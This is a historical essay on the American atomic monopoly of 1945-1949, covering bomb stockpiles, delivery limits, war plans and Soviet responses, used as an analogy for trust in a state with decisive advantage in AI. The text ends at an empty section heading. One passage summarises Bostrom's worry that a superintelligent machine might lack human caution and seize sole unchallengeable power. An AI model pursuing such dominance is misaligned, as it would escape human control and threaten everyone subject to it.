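# The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and whether rivals could trust a holder of decisive advantage in AI

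## What was the American atomic monopoly, and why is it compared with a lead in AI?

The American atomic monopoly was the period from 16 July 1945 to 29 August 1949 when only the United States had atomic bombs. It began with the first atomic test, in the New Mexico desert, and ended with the first Soviet test, in Kazakhstan. During those four years, the wartime alliance between the two countries broke down and the Cold War began. The United States used two bombs against Japan in August 1945 and none in war after that. In 1946 it offered to give up the weapon on conditions that the Soviet Union would not accept.

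Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken an interest in the American atomic monopoly because a lead in AI may raise a similar problem. Some of them expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and worry that the first state to have it could dictate terms to everyone else. Even if that state meant no harm, its rivals would have to decide whether they could safely believe that. The late 1940s are one of the few times when governments have actually had to face a question of this kind.

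During the monopoly, only the United States had finished atomic bombs and the industry to make more. The knowledge behind them was more widely shared. When the Second World War began, physicists in several countries already knew that a bomb was possible in theory. Britain started work first, then joined the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, as junior partner. Soviet spies inside the project kept Moscow informed. The American lead was therefore bound to end, but officials disagreed about when. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, gives two of their forecasts. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who directed the Manhattan Project, said in May 1945 that the Soviet Union would need twenty years, because he believed the United States could corner the world's high-grade uranium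 and thorium. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the government's wartime science, had come much closer in September 1944, when they advised that other countries could catch up within four years.

### From Trinity to the first Soviet test

Harry Truman learned that the United States was building an atomic bomb only after he became president, when Franklin Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. Three months later, on 16 July, the Manhattan Project set off the first one, a plutonium bomb, in the Trinity test at Alamogordo, New Mexico. Truman was at Potsdam, outside Berlin, for the last of the wartime summits. On 24 July he told Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but did not say what it was. Truman later wrote on the back of a photograph that Stalin had smiled and thanked him without knowing what he was talking about.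 Don't Know Much (2026), a history blog that reproduces the note, points out that Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies.

An American bomber destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. Truman, sailing home, learned of it from a secret message sent by Henry Stimson, his Secretary of War, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Truman Reports, “It is an Atomic Bomb”*. A second bomb fell on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan announced its surrender on the 15th. In a radio report on the day Nagasaki was bombed, which the history website Bunk reprints, Truman said that Britain, Canada and the United States would keep the secret of making the bomb until someone found a way to control it. He said Americans must make themselves "trustees of this new force".

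Stalin expanded the Soviet atomic programme without waiting to see how the Americans would behave as trustees of the bomb. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, an edict of the Soviet State Defense Committee set up a Special Committee to supervise all work on atomic energy. Its chairman was Lavrenty Beria, for years the head of Stalin's secret police, and its nine members included the physicist Igor Kurchatov. The Stanford historian David Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the Soviet effort, which had been small until then, became a crash programme from that date.

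In September 1945 James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, went to London to negotiate the peace with Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, and hoped that the bomb would make Molotov easier to deal with. Historians call this atomic diplomacy, which meant using possession of the bomb, openly or by hint, to win concessions. Stimson, who was about to retire, took a different approach and on 21 September proposed international control to the Cabinet. The term then meant placing atomic energy under a world body or a treaty, and it covered everything from sharing scientific papers to handing over the bombs.

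Truman expressed both moods in his Navy Day address on 27 October, a recording of which is held by the Truman Library. He told a crowd in Central Park that American possession of the bomb was "no threat to any nation" and that the country regarded its new power as "a sacred trust". He hoped that the world would one day outlaw atomic weapons. He then reviewed the fleet. Time magazine reported 47 ships in the Hudson and more than 1,200 Navy planes overhead.

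By December Byrnes had become ready at least to negotiate about international control. He met Molotov again in Moscow from 16 to 26 December 1945 and found the Soviet side surprisingly willing to have a United Nations commission on the subject. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, part of its official history of the Manhattan Project, records one Soviet condition: on security matters, the commission must answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The General Assembly created the commission in January 1946.

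To speak for the United States there, Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a seventy-five-year-old financier who had served presidents since the First World War. On 14 June 1946 Baruch presented what became known as the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would take charge of dangerous atomic work and the United States would dispose of its bombs at the end of a series of stages. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, banning atomic weapons first and arranging enforcement afterwards. In July, with the talks barely under way, the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Neither government shifted its position, and at the end of December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. In the same week Soviet physicists achieved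 a chain reaction in their first experimental reactor.

Diplomats kept discussing the plan into 1948, but the dispute had shifted to Europe. In March 1947 Truman asked Congress for aid to Greece and Turkey, and in February 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. The Western powers supplied the city by air, and in July Truman also sent B-29 bombers to Europe, the type that had bombed Hiroshima. Holloway considers this the most overt use of the bomb in support of foreign policy in those years, although these aircraft could not carry atomic weapons. The blockade ended in May 1949, a month after the United States joined Canada and ten West European countries in the North Atlantic Treaty and so promised to defend Western Europe.

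The Soviet Union exploded its own bomb near Semipalatinsk on 29 August 1949, twenty months later than the target date the Soviet government had set in 1946 and several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable. Washington learned of the test from air samples. This was the 112th alert of the American detection system, and earthquakes and other natural events had caused the other 111 (Burr, *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*). Some senior officials would not believe it until analysts brought them more evidence. The government had not expected a Soviet bomb that year, but when Truman announced the test on 23 September, he said that the government had always taken the probability of one into account (Truman Library, 1949).

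### Decisive advantage, and why rivals might not trust it

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. A country can be far stronger than its neighbours and still lack one, for example because it cannot reach them or because winning would bring losses it could not bear. The advantage is "perceived" when rivals or the holder believe it exists, whether or not it does, and that belief may be enough to start an arms race.

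A benevolent holder is a state with decisive advantage that sincerely intends not to use it to conquer or exploit others. A state can fit this definition whether or not others know its intentions. Truman described the United States in similar terms on Navy Day, and he may well have been right, but Stalin had to decide what to do without being able to verify Truman's intentions.

The weaker side has most reason to fear preventive war, which a state starts in order to stop a rival from growing stronger later. For the United States in 1946, this would have meant attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. A state launches a pre-emptive attack, by contrast, because it thinks it is about to be attacked. The difference matters here because a preventive war needs no provocation beyond the rival's catching up, which the Soviet Union was trying to do from August 1945 onwards.

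Two more ideas from the study of international politics can be explained with the same example of two neighbours. The first is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, even if neither means any harm. Suppose a man buys a large guard dog after a burglary, thinking only of burglars. The family on the other side of a low fence, who have small children, now feel less safe, so they buy a dog as well, and he begins to wonder what theirs is for.

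The commitment problem is that a state cannot bind its future self, so its rivals may not believe even a sincere promise not to exploit a later advantage. They may accept that its leaders mean what they say, but those leaders could change their minds after years of disputes, and their successors would not be bound by the promise. The United States had a presidential election in 1948, for example, and Stalin could not know who would control the bomb after it.

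The distinction affects what a well-meaning holder can do about the fear. If the neighbours only doubt the man's character, he can keep the dog muzzled whenever the children are out. This is a costly signal, an act that a well-meaning state would take but an ill-meaning one would not, because it would have to give up too much. A bully who muzzles his dog loses what he wanted it for. But the man can remove the muzzle later, so it is evidence only of what he is like this summer. If the neighbours are worried about next summer, he may have to give up the dog.

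### Why writers on AI return to the case

For part of the 1940s, the United States was the only state with atomic weapons. It thought itself well-meaning and offered to give them up under certain conditions, and this combination interests people who think about a lead in AI. Zaidi and Dafoe call it a rare moment in which influential people inside the state with the monopoly seriously considered ending it. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, reports that experts and officials regularly compare the dawn of superintelligence with the atomic age, including the brief American monopoly. It also cites a recent forecast that the only country with superintelligence might outmatch its rivals as completely as the Spanish conquerors of Mexico outmatched the Aztecs. The business journal Dialogue Review summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom as arguing that the United States might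 have turned its monopoly into a "singleton", a single power that nobody could challenge, but was held back by human caution about cost and risk. A superintelligent machine, on his account, might not be so cautious. This worry is somewhat different because it concerns the machine rather than the government that owns it, but it rests on the same reading of the 1940s, that the United States could have used its monopoly to dominate other states.

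Bombs and AI systems differ in important ways, beginning with the fact that private companies build most AI. The American monopoly is also a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They prefer to learn from how the people involved reasoned than from how things turned out. They add that historians have had much less to work with on the Soviet side than on the American. That gap matters here because it was Soviet leaders who had to decide whether to trust the United States.

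What the case can teach about AI depends on three questions about the 1940s. The first is whether the American advantage was decisive. If American bombs could not have beaten the Soviet Union, the episode shows how states behave when one of them has a large lead, and applying it to an overwhelming lead takes further argument. The second is whether Stalin feared the advantage. He might have feared destruction, or only pressure in negotiations, or he might have thought the bomb overrated, and each of these would have called for a different kind of reassurance. The third is whether the United States could have removed the fear by anything it said, did or gave up. If so, diplomacy failed in 1946, and a later holder of such an advantage might do better. If not, even real American good intentions could not have reassured him.

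## How much could the monopoly have achieved in a war?

Whether the American advantage was decisive depends first on the number of bombs, which was very small for most of the monopoly. The Department of Energy (1993) puts the stockpile at nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947, fifty in 1948 and 170 in 1949. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) treats these as the official figures. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, gives higher figures of 110 for 1948 and 235 for 1949, as does Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in the standard collection of American historical statistics.

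| Year | Official stockpile | Built that year | Retired that year | NRDC figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 6 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 3 | 235 |

Most of the gap probably arises because the two series count bombs at different times of year. The NRDC figures are for the end of each year, while the official ones look like midyear counts, since *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle 2026), an essay on American war planning, gives barely fifty bombs for June 1948. Each NRDC figure is also the average of that year's official figure and the next year's, rounded up where necessary. For 1948, 110 is halfway between 50 and 170. The two series therefore seem to describe the same arsenal six months apart. Adding the 43 bombs built in 1948 to the 13 already in the stockpile, without subtracting the six retired, gives a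 count of 56 for that year.

These were small weapons by later standards. The 170 bombs of 1949 had a combined explosive force of about 4.2 million tons of TNT, by the Department of Energy's figures. Holloway notes that in 1954 the United States tested a single hydrogen bomb with a force of fifteen million tons.

Very few people knew at the time how many bombs the United States had. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that governed atomic energy, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Truman kept the figure even from the officers who drew up the war plans. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994) reports that, as a result, several plans had far more targets than there were bombs.

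### Getting the bombs to their targets

The bombs in the stockpile were not ready for use. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, had custody of them and would assemble them and hand them to the military only on the president's order. Njolstad writes that a crew of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one bomb of the type that made up the whole 1948 stockpile. At that speed, three crews would have needed more than three weeks to prepare the 34 bombs that one 1947 war plan required. The United States also stored no bomb parts abroad during the monopoly, so it would have had to fly them to its forward bases and assemble them there.

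The Strategic Air Command, which the Army Air Forces set up in March 1946 for long-range bombing, was responsible for dropping the bombs. By 1947 demobilisation had cut its manpower to half strength, and it had 22 B-29s that could carry an atomic bomb, according to Battle. The B-29 could not reach most Soviet targets from the United States and return, so planners counted on airfields in England, Egypt and Okinawa. The area around Cairo and Suez had one suitable runway, and nobody was sure that it would take a B-29 carrying an atomic bomb. Planners also thought the few 6,000-foot runways in Britain were inadequate for the B-29. Air Force leaders quietly accepted that some crews would have to fly one way. During the Berlin blockade, much of the transport fleet that would have carried the bomb parts overseas was supplying the city.

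Crews who got into the air might not have found their targets. The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949, and the target folders it gave bomber crews were out of date and often wrong. Its main source was Project Wringer, a programme begun in 1946 to question veterans of the war against the Soviet Union who were living in Germany, Austria and Japan. By 1947 the Air Force had listed some 4,000 Soviet industrial targets, but many were either impossible to locate or no longer worth bombing.

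It was also unclear how many bombers would reach their targets. Planners believed that the Soviet Union had up to 15,000 anti-aircraft guns but could not tell how good their crews were, and American fighters did not have the range to escort the bombers. In October 1948 Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the Navy, told a budget committee that the Navy had "honest and sincere misgivings" about whether unescorted bombers could carry out their missions. The Navy was competing with the Air Force for money, which is a reason to discount his opinion. But James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, also had doubts, which led the Pentagon to create a study group, the Weapons System Evaluation Group, in December 1948. In early 1950 the group estimated that, under the current war plan, the Strategic Air Command would lose half its bombers in a daylight raid or a third at night.

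The command improved after General Curtis LeMay took it over in October 1948 and replaced its senior officers, mostly with men who had served with him in the Pacific. Even so, only 44 per cent of its aircraft were fit for combat during 1949, and mechanics were taking apart B-29s in storage to keep the others flying.

### The war plans

American planners expected a war to begin with a Soviet advance into Western Europe and did not expect to stop it. By Battle's count, the Soviets had 175 divisions in 1948 and Eastern Europe had 75 more, against fewer than twenty American and West European ones. Planners hoped to compensate by dropping atomic bombs on the industry that supplied the Soviet army.

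The first set of plans, Pincher, dates from 1946. Air planners worked out that seventeen cities had 67 per cent of Soviet oil production and marked them for atomic attack as early as possible in a war. General Frank Everest of the Air Force admitted that there would not be enough planes in the near future for all the bases on the charts. Broiler, which followed in 1947, allotted 34 bombs to 24 cities, including seven to Moscow. If that did not stop Soviet war production, the Air Force was to repeat the attack. The planners assumed that they would have at least a hundred bombs, but the official count for that year is thirteen.

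In Njolstad's account, these early plans aimed to force a quick surrender by paralysing the enemy's will with one massive blow. Halfmoon, drawn up in 1948, kept the atomic attack but covered the ground war more fully. Western armies would make a fighting retreat to the Rhine while bombers struck from England, Egypt and Okinawa. The first seventy bombs were to destroy 72 per cent of Soviet oil production, but the United States then had about fifty.

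The Trojan war plan, introduced in January 1949, came closer to what the country possessed. According to Battle, it called for dropping 147 of that year's 170 bombs on seventy cities. The Strategic Air Command planned to finish in about thirty days. In the first two weeks, it would bomb the thirty most important cities and reconnoitre the other forty from the air, because it did not yet know enough about them.

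Offtackle, the plan that replaced Trojan, raised the total to 220 bombs on 104 cities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, approved it in December 1949 according to Holloway, or in February 1950 according to Battle. The monopoly had just ended by then, but Offtackle gives the clearest picture of the war that American planners had come to expect. They assumed that bombing would not halt the Soviet offensives in Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. The Western Allies would lose the European mainland but hold Britain and North Africa, roughly their position in 1942 and 1943. They would keep bombing the Soviet Union while they built up their armies, then fight their way back into Europe in campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945. The war would last years, and Western Europe would be occupied for much of it.

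Njolstad finds that planners still hoped in the early 1950s to force a quick surrender, but the Offtackle plan did not depend on one. The plan still relied heavily on air power, and the Weapons System Evaluation Group found that the Strategic Air Command could support only a third of the planned flights.

### What the Harmon committee found

In October 1948 Forrestal asked the Joint Chiefs what the planned atomic attack would do to the Soviet war effort. They assigned the question to six officers, two each from the Army, Navy and Air Force, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. In May 1949 *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, even if every bomb in the Trojan war plan reached its target. The officers did not assess whether the bombs would get there, as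 the Joint Chiefs were studying that separately.

The officers had wanted to assess Soviet industry plant by plant, but American intelligence knew too little for that, so they used two rougher methods. For seven kinds of target with better information, including oil, steel and aircraft, they used the expected bombing accuracy and blast radius to estimate how much capacity the bombs would wreck. For industry as a whole, they estimated what share of the built-up area of Soviet cities the bombs would destroy or damage, and assumed that industry would suffer in about the same proportion. They warned that their figures looked more exact than the evidence justified.

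The Harmon report estimated that the Soviet Union would lose 30 to 40 per cent of its industrial capacity, but could eventually repair the damage if the attacks stopped. The oil industry would be hit hardest, with severe damage to 60 to 75 per cent of refining and up to 95 per cent of the capacity to make high-grade aviation fuel. Steel would lose 35 to 50 per cent. Electricity generation would be almost unaffected, and a mostly unskilled workforce could soon repair the railway lines. Harmon and colleagues therefore expected the Soviet army to advance at almost full speed at first, using the supplies it already had, and to weaken later as fuel and equipment ran short. By then it might have overrun most of Western Europe.

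The attack could kill 2.7 million people and cause another four million casualties, in cities with 28 million inhabitants. But the Soviet Union had lost about ten times as many lives in the war against Germany without surrendering. The committee had also studied the bombing of Germany, where factories had maintained their output, and increased it for some essential goods, until the Allied air attacks became overwhelming in 1944. But it expected Soviet industry to recover less efficiently than German industry had, and with great difficulty.

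On morale, the officers concluded that the bombing would confirm for most Soviet people what their government had told them about foreign powers and make them more willing to fight, though a minority might turn against the regime. The shock would also create a crisis that the Allies could exploit if their armies and propagandists moved quickly, but under the war plans those armies would be retreating at the time. This is the least certain part of the study. The committee relied on books about the Soviet people and interviews with experts, and the Joint Chiefs described the result as informed opinion on "an admittedly abstruse and controversial matter".

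Harmon's committee still did not advise against using the bomb. It called the bomb the only way to do rapid, serious damage to the Soviet ability to make war, and thought that using it early would save many Allied lives. It wanted the United States to be ready to deliver as many bombs as possible. Battle reports that a committee of senior Pentagon strategists thought the industrial estimate too cautious.

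Harmon and colleagues said that the United States did not know enough about Soviet atomic installations to justify aiming any bombs at them. They also had no evidence that the bombs meant for the seventy cities would destroy much of the Soviet atomic programme by chance. The United States could therefore have fought a terrible war without being sure of preventing a Soviet bomb.

### How long officials thought the monopoly would last

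Washington might have worked harder to remove these limits if it had known how soon the monopoly would end. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* records three more forecasts that General Groves made in the autumn of 1945. In September he told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need seven to ten years to build a bomb at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that a powerful country starting without any particular ideas would need five to twenty years. In November he told the Senate that the Soviet Union would need fifteen to twenty years, more likely twenty, if it worked in complete secrecy.

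The CIA came closer but was still wrong. In September 1948 it predicted that the first Soviet test would probably take place in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The test took place eleven months after that forecast.

Groves was still counting on his control, through a secret trust, of 97 per cent of the world's known uranium supply. Most other forecasters did not know about this control, and most people believed uranium was rare, but it turned out to be fairly plentiful once governments started looking for it. Groves also knew more than the other forecasters about Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, but he seems not to have taken it into account. In Gordin's view, though, the biggest mistake was to assume that the Soviet economy would operate normally. Stalin could put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population, strip factories from Central and Eastern Europe,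 and send prospectors across Central Asia without having to worry about public unrest.

Physicists who knew their Soviet colleagues tended to give shorter estimates. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that other countries could build a bomb in about five years, or around 1951. Gordin gives the physicists only partial credit, because the obstacles Groves had stressed, the shortage of uranium and the state of Soviet industry, slowed the Soviet programme most.

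He also thinks that the forecasters' agreement on five years was falsely reassuring. Some may have meant five years to a working reactor and others to a test or a usable arsenal, but they seldom said which. People who had said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949.

### Could Washington have made the advantage decisive?

Battle's description of American atomic power before 1950 as largely a paper tiger is fair for 1946 and 1947 but too dismissive for 1949. By then the bombs could have killed millions of people and crippled the Soviet oil industry, even with heavy bomber losses. If only half the bombs in Trojan had reached their targets, the Harmon committee's figures would still imply about 1.5 million dead.

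The monopoly could also arguably have been decisive if Washington had wanted it to be. The United States built four bombs in 1947 and 123 in 1949, so it could have built them much faster fairly soon after the war. But Truman did not order a large increase in production of bomb material until autumn 1949. In 1948 he tried to hold the whole military budget to $15 billion when the services were asking for $29 billion, partly because he feared that rearmament would provoke the Soviet Union. The monopoly itself made this restraint easier. Freedman and Michaels (2019), in *Strategy for an Atomic Monopoly*, argue that as long as only the United States had the bomb, it could avoid hard choices about military strategy.

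If Truman had instead kept up a wartime effort from August 1945 and been willing to kill any number of Soviet civilians, he might have destroyed one city after another until Moscow gave in. The Soviet Union could not have done the same to American cities. Some airmen believed something similar at the time, and in 1947 the Air Force was suggesting that well-chosen atomic and conventional strikes could "kill a nation" by wrecking its government and key industries, winning a war in days.

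The weakness of the war plans did not come from reluctance to kill civilians. Some Air Force leaders had moral objections to bombing cities, but the plans still relied on it, and Njolstad finds no sign that Truman would have let such objections decide the targets. His reasons for not starting a war are a separate matter.

More bombs would have helped only if the Air Force could deliver them. If the United States had reached its 1949 total of 170 bombs two years early, it would have had more bombs than its aircraft could probably deliver. In 1947 it had 22 aircraft that could carry them. If it had lost a third of the remaining aircraft on every raid, the rate that the Pentagon's analysts later expected at night, the whole force would have managed about 66 flights, and some of those planes would have gone down before they reached their targets. That loss rate may be too high for 1947, before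 the Soviet Union had strengthened its air defences. A government in a hurry would also have modified more of its many wartime B-29s, and it could have lengthened runways.

Speeding up target intelligence would have been much harder. Above all, the bombers could not have occupied the Soviet Union or protected Western Europe, and the United States had sent most of its army home. To impose its will, it would have had to either frighten the Soviet leaders into surrender or fight the long war foreseen in Offtackle. The Harmon committee did not expect them to surrender even if seventy cities were ruined. Holloway concludes that neither American nor Soviet planners in these years thought the bomb alone would win a world war.

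The United States would probably have won such a war, because it could have kept making bombs and most Soviet attacks could not have reached its factories. But victory would have come only after years of fighting and the loss of the allies the monopoly was meant to protect, so the monopoly was not a decisive advantage in the sense used here. An all-out programme from 1945 might have produced such an advantage before the Soviet test. Truman would have had to start preparing for war against the Soviet Union while it was still an ally, and while the general who knew most about the bomb was telling Congress that the monopoly might last twenty years.

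## How did the Soviet leadership read the monopoly?

The Soviet records that historians have read since the late 1980s suggest that Stalin worried most that American diplomats would use the bomb to extract concessions without a war. He worried less about an American atomic attack, either within months or in another world war years later.

### Hiroshima as a move against the Soviet Union

In the summer of 1945 Stalin was preparing to enter the war against Japan. In return, Roosevelt and Churchill had promised him the southern half of Sakhalin, the Kuril Islands, and control over railways and ports in Manchuria. The Soviet army moved half a million men from Europe to the Far East, while Soviet diplomats stalled the Japanese, who were hinting at peace. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), Holloway says Hiroshima took Stalin by surprise. Stalin brought the Soviet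 attack forward by forty-eight hours because he feared the war would end before he had earned what he was promised.

Stalin concluded that the Americans had aimed the bomb at him as well as at Japan. Holloway explains in American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that Stalin thought Japan was already beaten, so the bombing seemed unnecessary. Stalin saw it as a cunning way to deny the Soviet Union its gains in Asia, and as a warning to be more accommodating about the postwar settlement in Europe.

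Stalin was partly right. Holloway judges that Truman mainly wanted to make Japan surrender but also expected the bomb to help him deal with Stalin. Nobody in Moscow could tell how much each motive had mattered. American leaders who cared only about ending the war might have dropped the same two bombs, so Stalin could not have learned from the bombing alone whether the Americans also wanted leverage over him.

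Stalin's spies had told him a good deal about the American bomb. A report to Beria in the summer of 1945 said that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on about 10 July. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a magazine summary of Holloway's book on the Soviet project, adds that the spy Klaus Fuchs had reported an American plan to use the weapon on Japan if the test succeeded. Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew of such a plan. Whether or not Moscow knew of the plan, the Soviet leaders had not understood how much the bomb would matter in international politics.

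### The crash programme

In September 1942 Stalin signed a directive to find out whether an atomic bomb was possible. The resulting project was still small in May 1945, when Beria and Kurchatov were asking for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Holloway estimates that the whole project then employed at most about a thousand people. By 1951, according to official Soviet figures, it involved more than 600,000. About 200,000 of these were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany.

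The turning point was the decree of 20 August 1945, which created Beria's Special Committee and the First Chief Directorate, which was to manage the new plants. In internal documents, officials called the bomb "Problem Number One". In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense, although the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people and much of its industry.

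Finding enough uranium was the worst difficulty. When Stalin signed the decree, his officials did not know where it would come from. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on his first reactor. Large deposits turned up in 1946 in the Erzgebirge mountains, in the Soviet zone of Germany.

Spies helped the Soviet project, though perhaps less than their reputation suggests. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that about a thousand pages of useful secret material reached the project, but that the Americans had published much of what it needed. The Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project, came out on 12 August 1945, and the Soviet government translated it and distributed it widely. The most valuable secret was that plutonium had to be squeezed from all sides by conventional explosives, because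 it explodes too early if one piece is fired into another. Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, told Moscow this. Ted Hall, a young American physicist there, did so independently.

Kurchatov and his chief designer, Yulii Khariton, copied the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to work quickly. Holloway estimates that they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, so espionage probably shortened the monopoly by two or three years.

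Stalin also had to plan for the years before a Soviet bomb existed. The Soviet Union strengthened its air defences against an American atomic offensive, reorganised its ground and air forces for large operations, and invested in radar, jet aircraft and rockets. From fragmentary evidence, Holloway thinks that by 1950 Soviet planners expected much the same war as Offtackle did, in which the Soviet army would drive the Western powers out of Europe and the Middle East.

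A large army in Europe was therefore the nearest thing Stalin had to an answer to the bomb. Its size was disputed in public. In October 1946 Stalin told Hugh Baillie, president of the United Press news agency, that he had only 60 divisions in the west and would cut them to 40 (Baillie, 1946). Churchill had just claimed there were about 200. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1946) recommended an open mind about the promised cut.

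The troops are weaker evidence of atomic fear than the crash programme, because they also guarded against a German revival and kept friendly governments in power in Eastern Europe. Stalin would have wanted both even if nobody had invented the bomb.

### War now, war later, or pressure

Stalin does not seem to have expected an American attack in the late 1940s. The United States was sending its soldiers home, its people were tired of war, and Holloway says Stalin told various people that there would be no war for the time being. Stalin was also willing to raise tension, most obviously by blockading Berlin, which would have been reckless if he had thought Truman was looking for an excuse to bomb the Soviet Union.

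Stalin was still somewhat uneasy. The Soviet government kept its 1949 test secret and made misleading claims after Truman announced it. Holloway takes this as a sign that Stalin did not think one successful test had made the country safe. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until 1 November. During the Korean War, which began in 1950, Stalin came to think that a larger war might be closer, perhaps in 1954.

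In the 1940s Stalin was planning for a distant war. In a speech at the Bolshoi Theatre in February 1946, he repeated Lenin's theory that imperialism causes wars and said that more wars should be expected as long as it lasted. He seems to have expected the next one in twenty or thirty years, after Germany and Japan had recovered, as Germany had after 1918. The capitalist powers would then fall out with one another, and the Soviet Union would be drawn in. Many Western readers thought he was announcing a war of his own. Holloway considers that reading too alarmist, because Stalin was preparing for a war he did not want.

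On this theory, the danger came from rivalry among capitalist states, so an American promise not to use the bomb would have done little to reduce it. Stalin might have believed everything Truman said in his Navy Day speech and still wanted a Soviet bomb for the 1960s.

Stalin did, however, see Western pressure as a danger from the first weeks of peace. The best evidence comes from the cables he sent during his Black Sea holiday, which began in October 1945. Molotov, left in charge in Moscow, had relaxed the censorship of foreign correspondents and had Pravda print a speech in which Churchill praised Stalin. *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (Pechatnov, 1999) reproduces the angry replies, in which Stalin told his colleagues that Churchill's praise was camouflage for hostility and that too many Soviet officials fell into "infantile ecstasy" when Western leaders said something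 kind.

In early December Stalin cabled three other members of the leadership, Beria, Georgy Malenkov and Anastas Mikoyan, that he could no longer consider Molotov his first deputy. They summoned Molotov, read him the cable, and reported that he had shed some tears. Molotov apologized in writing. Stalin let him wait two days, then wrote to all four men on 9 December, allowing Molotov back into the group. He wrote that Molotov had given in to American "pressure and intimidation" and had naively hoped to placate the West. He argued that the Soviet Union would achieve nothing serious with partners such as the United States and Britain if it showed uncertainty, and that it needed a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness".

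Holloway quotes those words as Stalin's policy towards the bomb, but the letter, as Pechatnov gives it, never mentions the bomb. Stalin's examples of successful tenacity are elections in Bulgaria and Yugoslavia and the exclusion of France and China from the next meeting of foreign ministers. The letter shows that he feared looking weak. Both historians infer the connection with the bomb, and Pechatnov writes that Stalin saw toughness as the best way to devalue the new American "atomic ace". The inference is reasonable, because Stalin had made the Soviet bomb the country's first priority less than four months earlier and believed the Americans would use theirs as a political weapon, as Byrnes did hope to do.

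The cables also show how Stalin responded to an American offer. In September 1945 Byrnes suggested a treaty to keep Germany disarmed for twenty to twenty-five years. Germany had invaded Russia twice in thirty years, and Molotov thought the idea worth supporting if the Americans made some concessions in the Balkans. Stalin replied that Byrnes wanted to distract Moscow from Japan, gain an equal say in Europe and undermine Soviet alliances there. Pechatnov remarks on Stalin's rare talent for imagining the worst possible motive. He adds that Stalin had a motive of his own, since he expected the Americans to leave Europe soon. A sincere offer could therefore fail because Stalin misread it, or because he understood it and did not want to share Europe with the Americans.

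The following year Nikolai Novikov, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, sent Moscow a long account of American aims. Soviet intelligence had obtained a copy of a telegram about Soviet behaviour that the American diplomat George Kennan had sent from Moscow, and Novikov's superiors ordered something comparable. Novikov (1946), in *Telegram from Nikolai Novikov, Soviet Ambassador to the US*, dated 27 September, described the United States as bent on world domination. He cited plans for 228 bases and radio stations in the Atlantic and 258 in the Pacific, and military spending of $13 billion in a federal budget of $36 billion. He considered Truman politically unstable and thought he had let reactionaries take over foreign policy from Roosevelt's followers.

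Novikov named the atomic bomb only once in the telegram, when he noted that some Americans were openly calling for war against the Soviet Union and threatening to use the bomb. He wrote that the main goal of this campaign was to pressure the Soviet Union politically into making concessions, and that it also frightened the American public into paying for a large army and navy. He believed, or at least wrote, that the most warlike American circles were planning a future war, but he said nobody could tell when it would come.

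Not Even Past's *After WWII a Soviet View of U.S. Intentions* leaves open whether Novikov described American policy as he saw it or as his superiors wished to see it. After what had happened to Molotov, a Soviet diplomat would have needed courage to report that the Americans meant well. The telegram is therefore better evidence of what people could safely say in Moscow than of Novikov's own judgement. Even if American intentions had been entirely benevolent, Stalin's officials would have been slow to tell him.

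### What Stalin said in public

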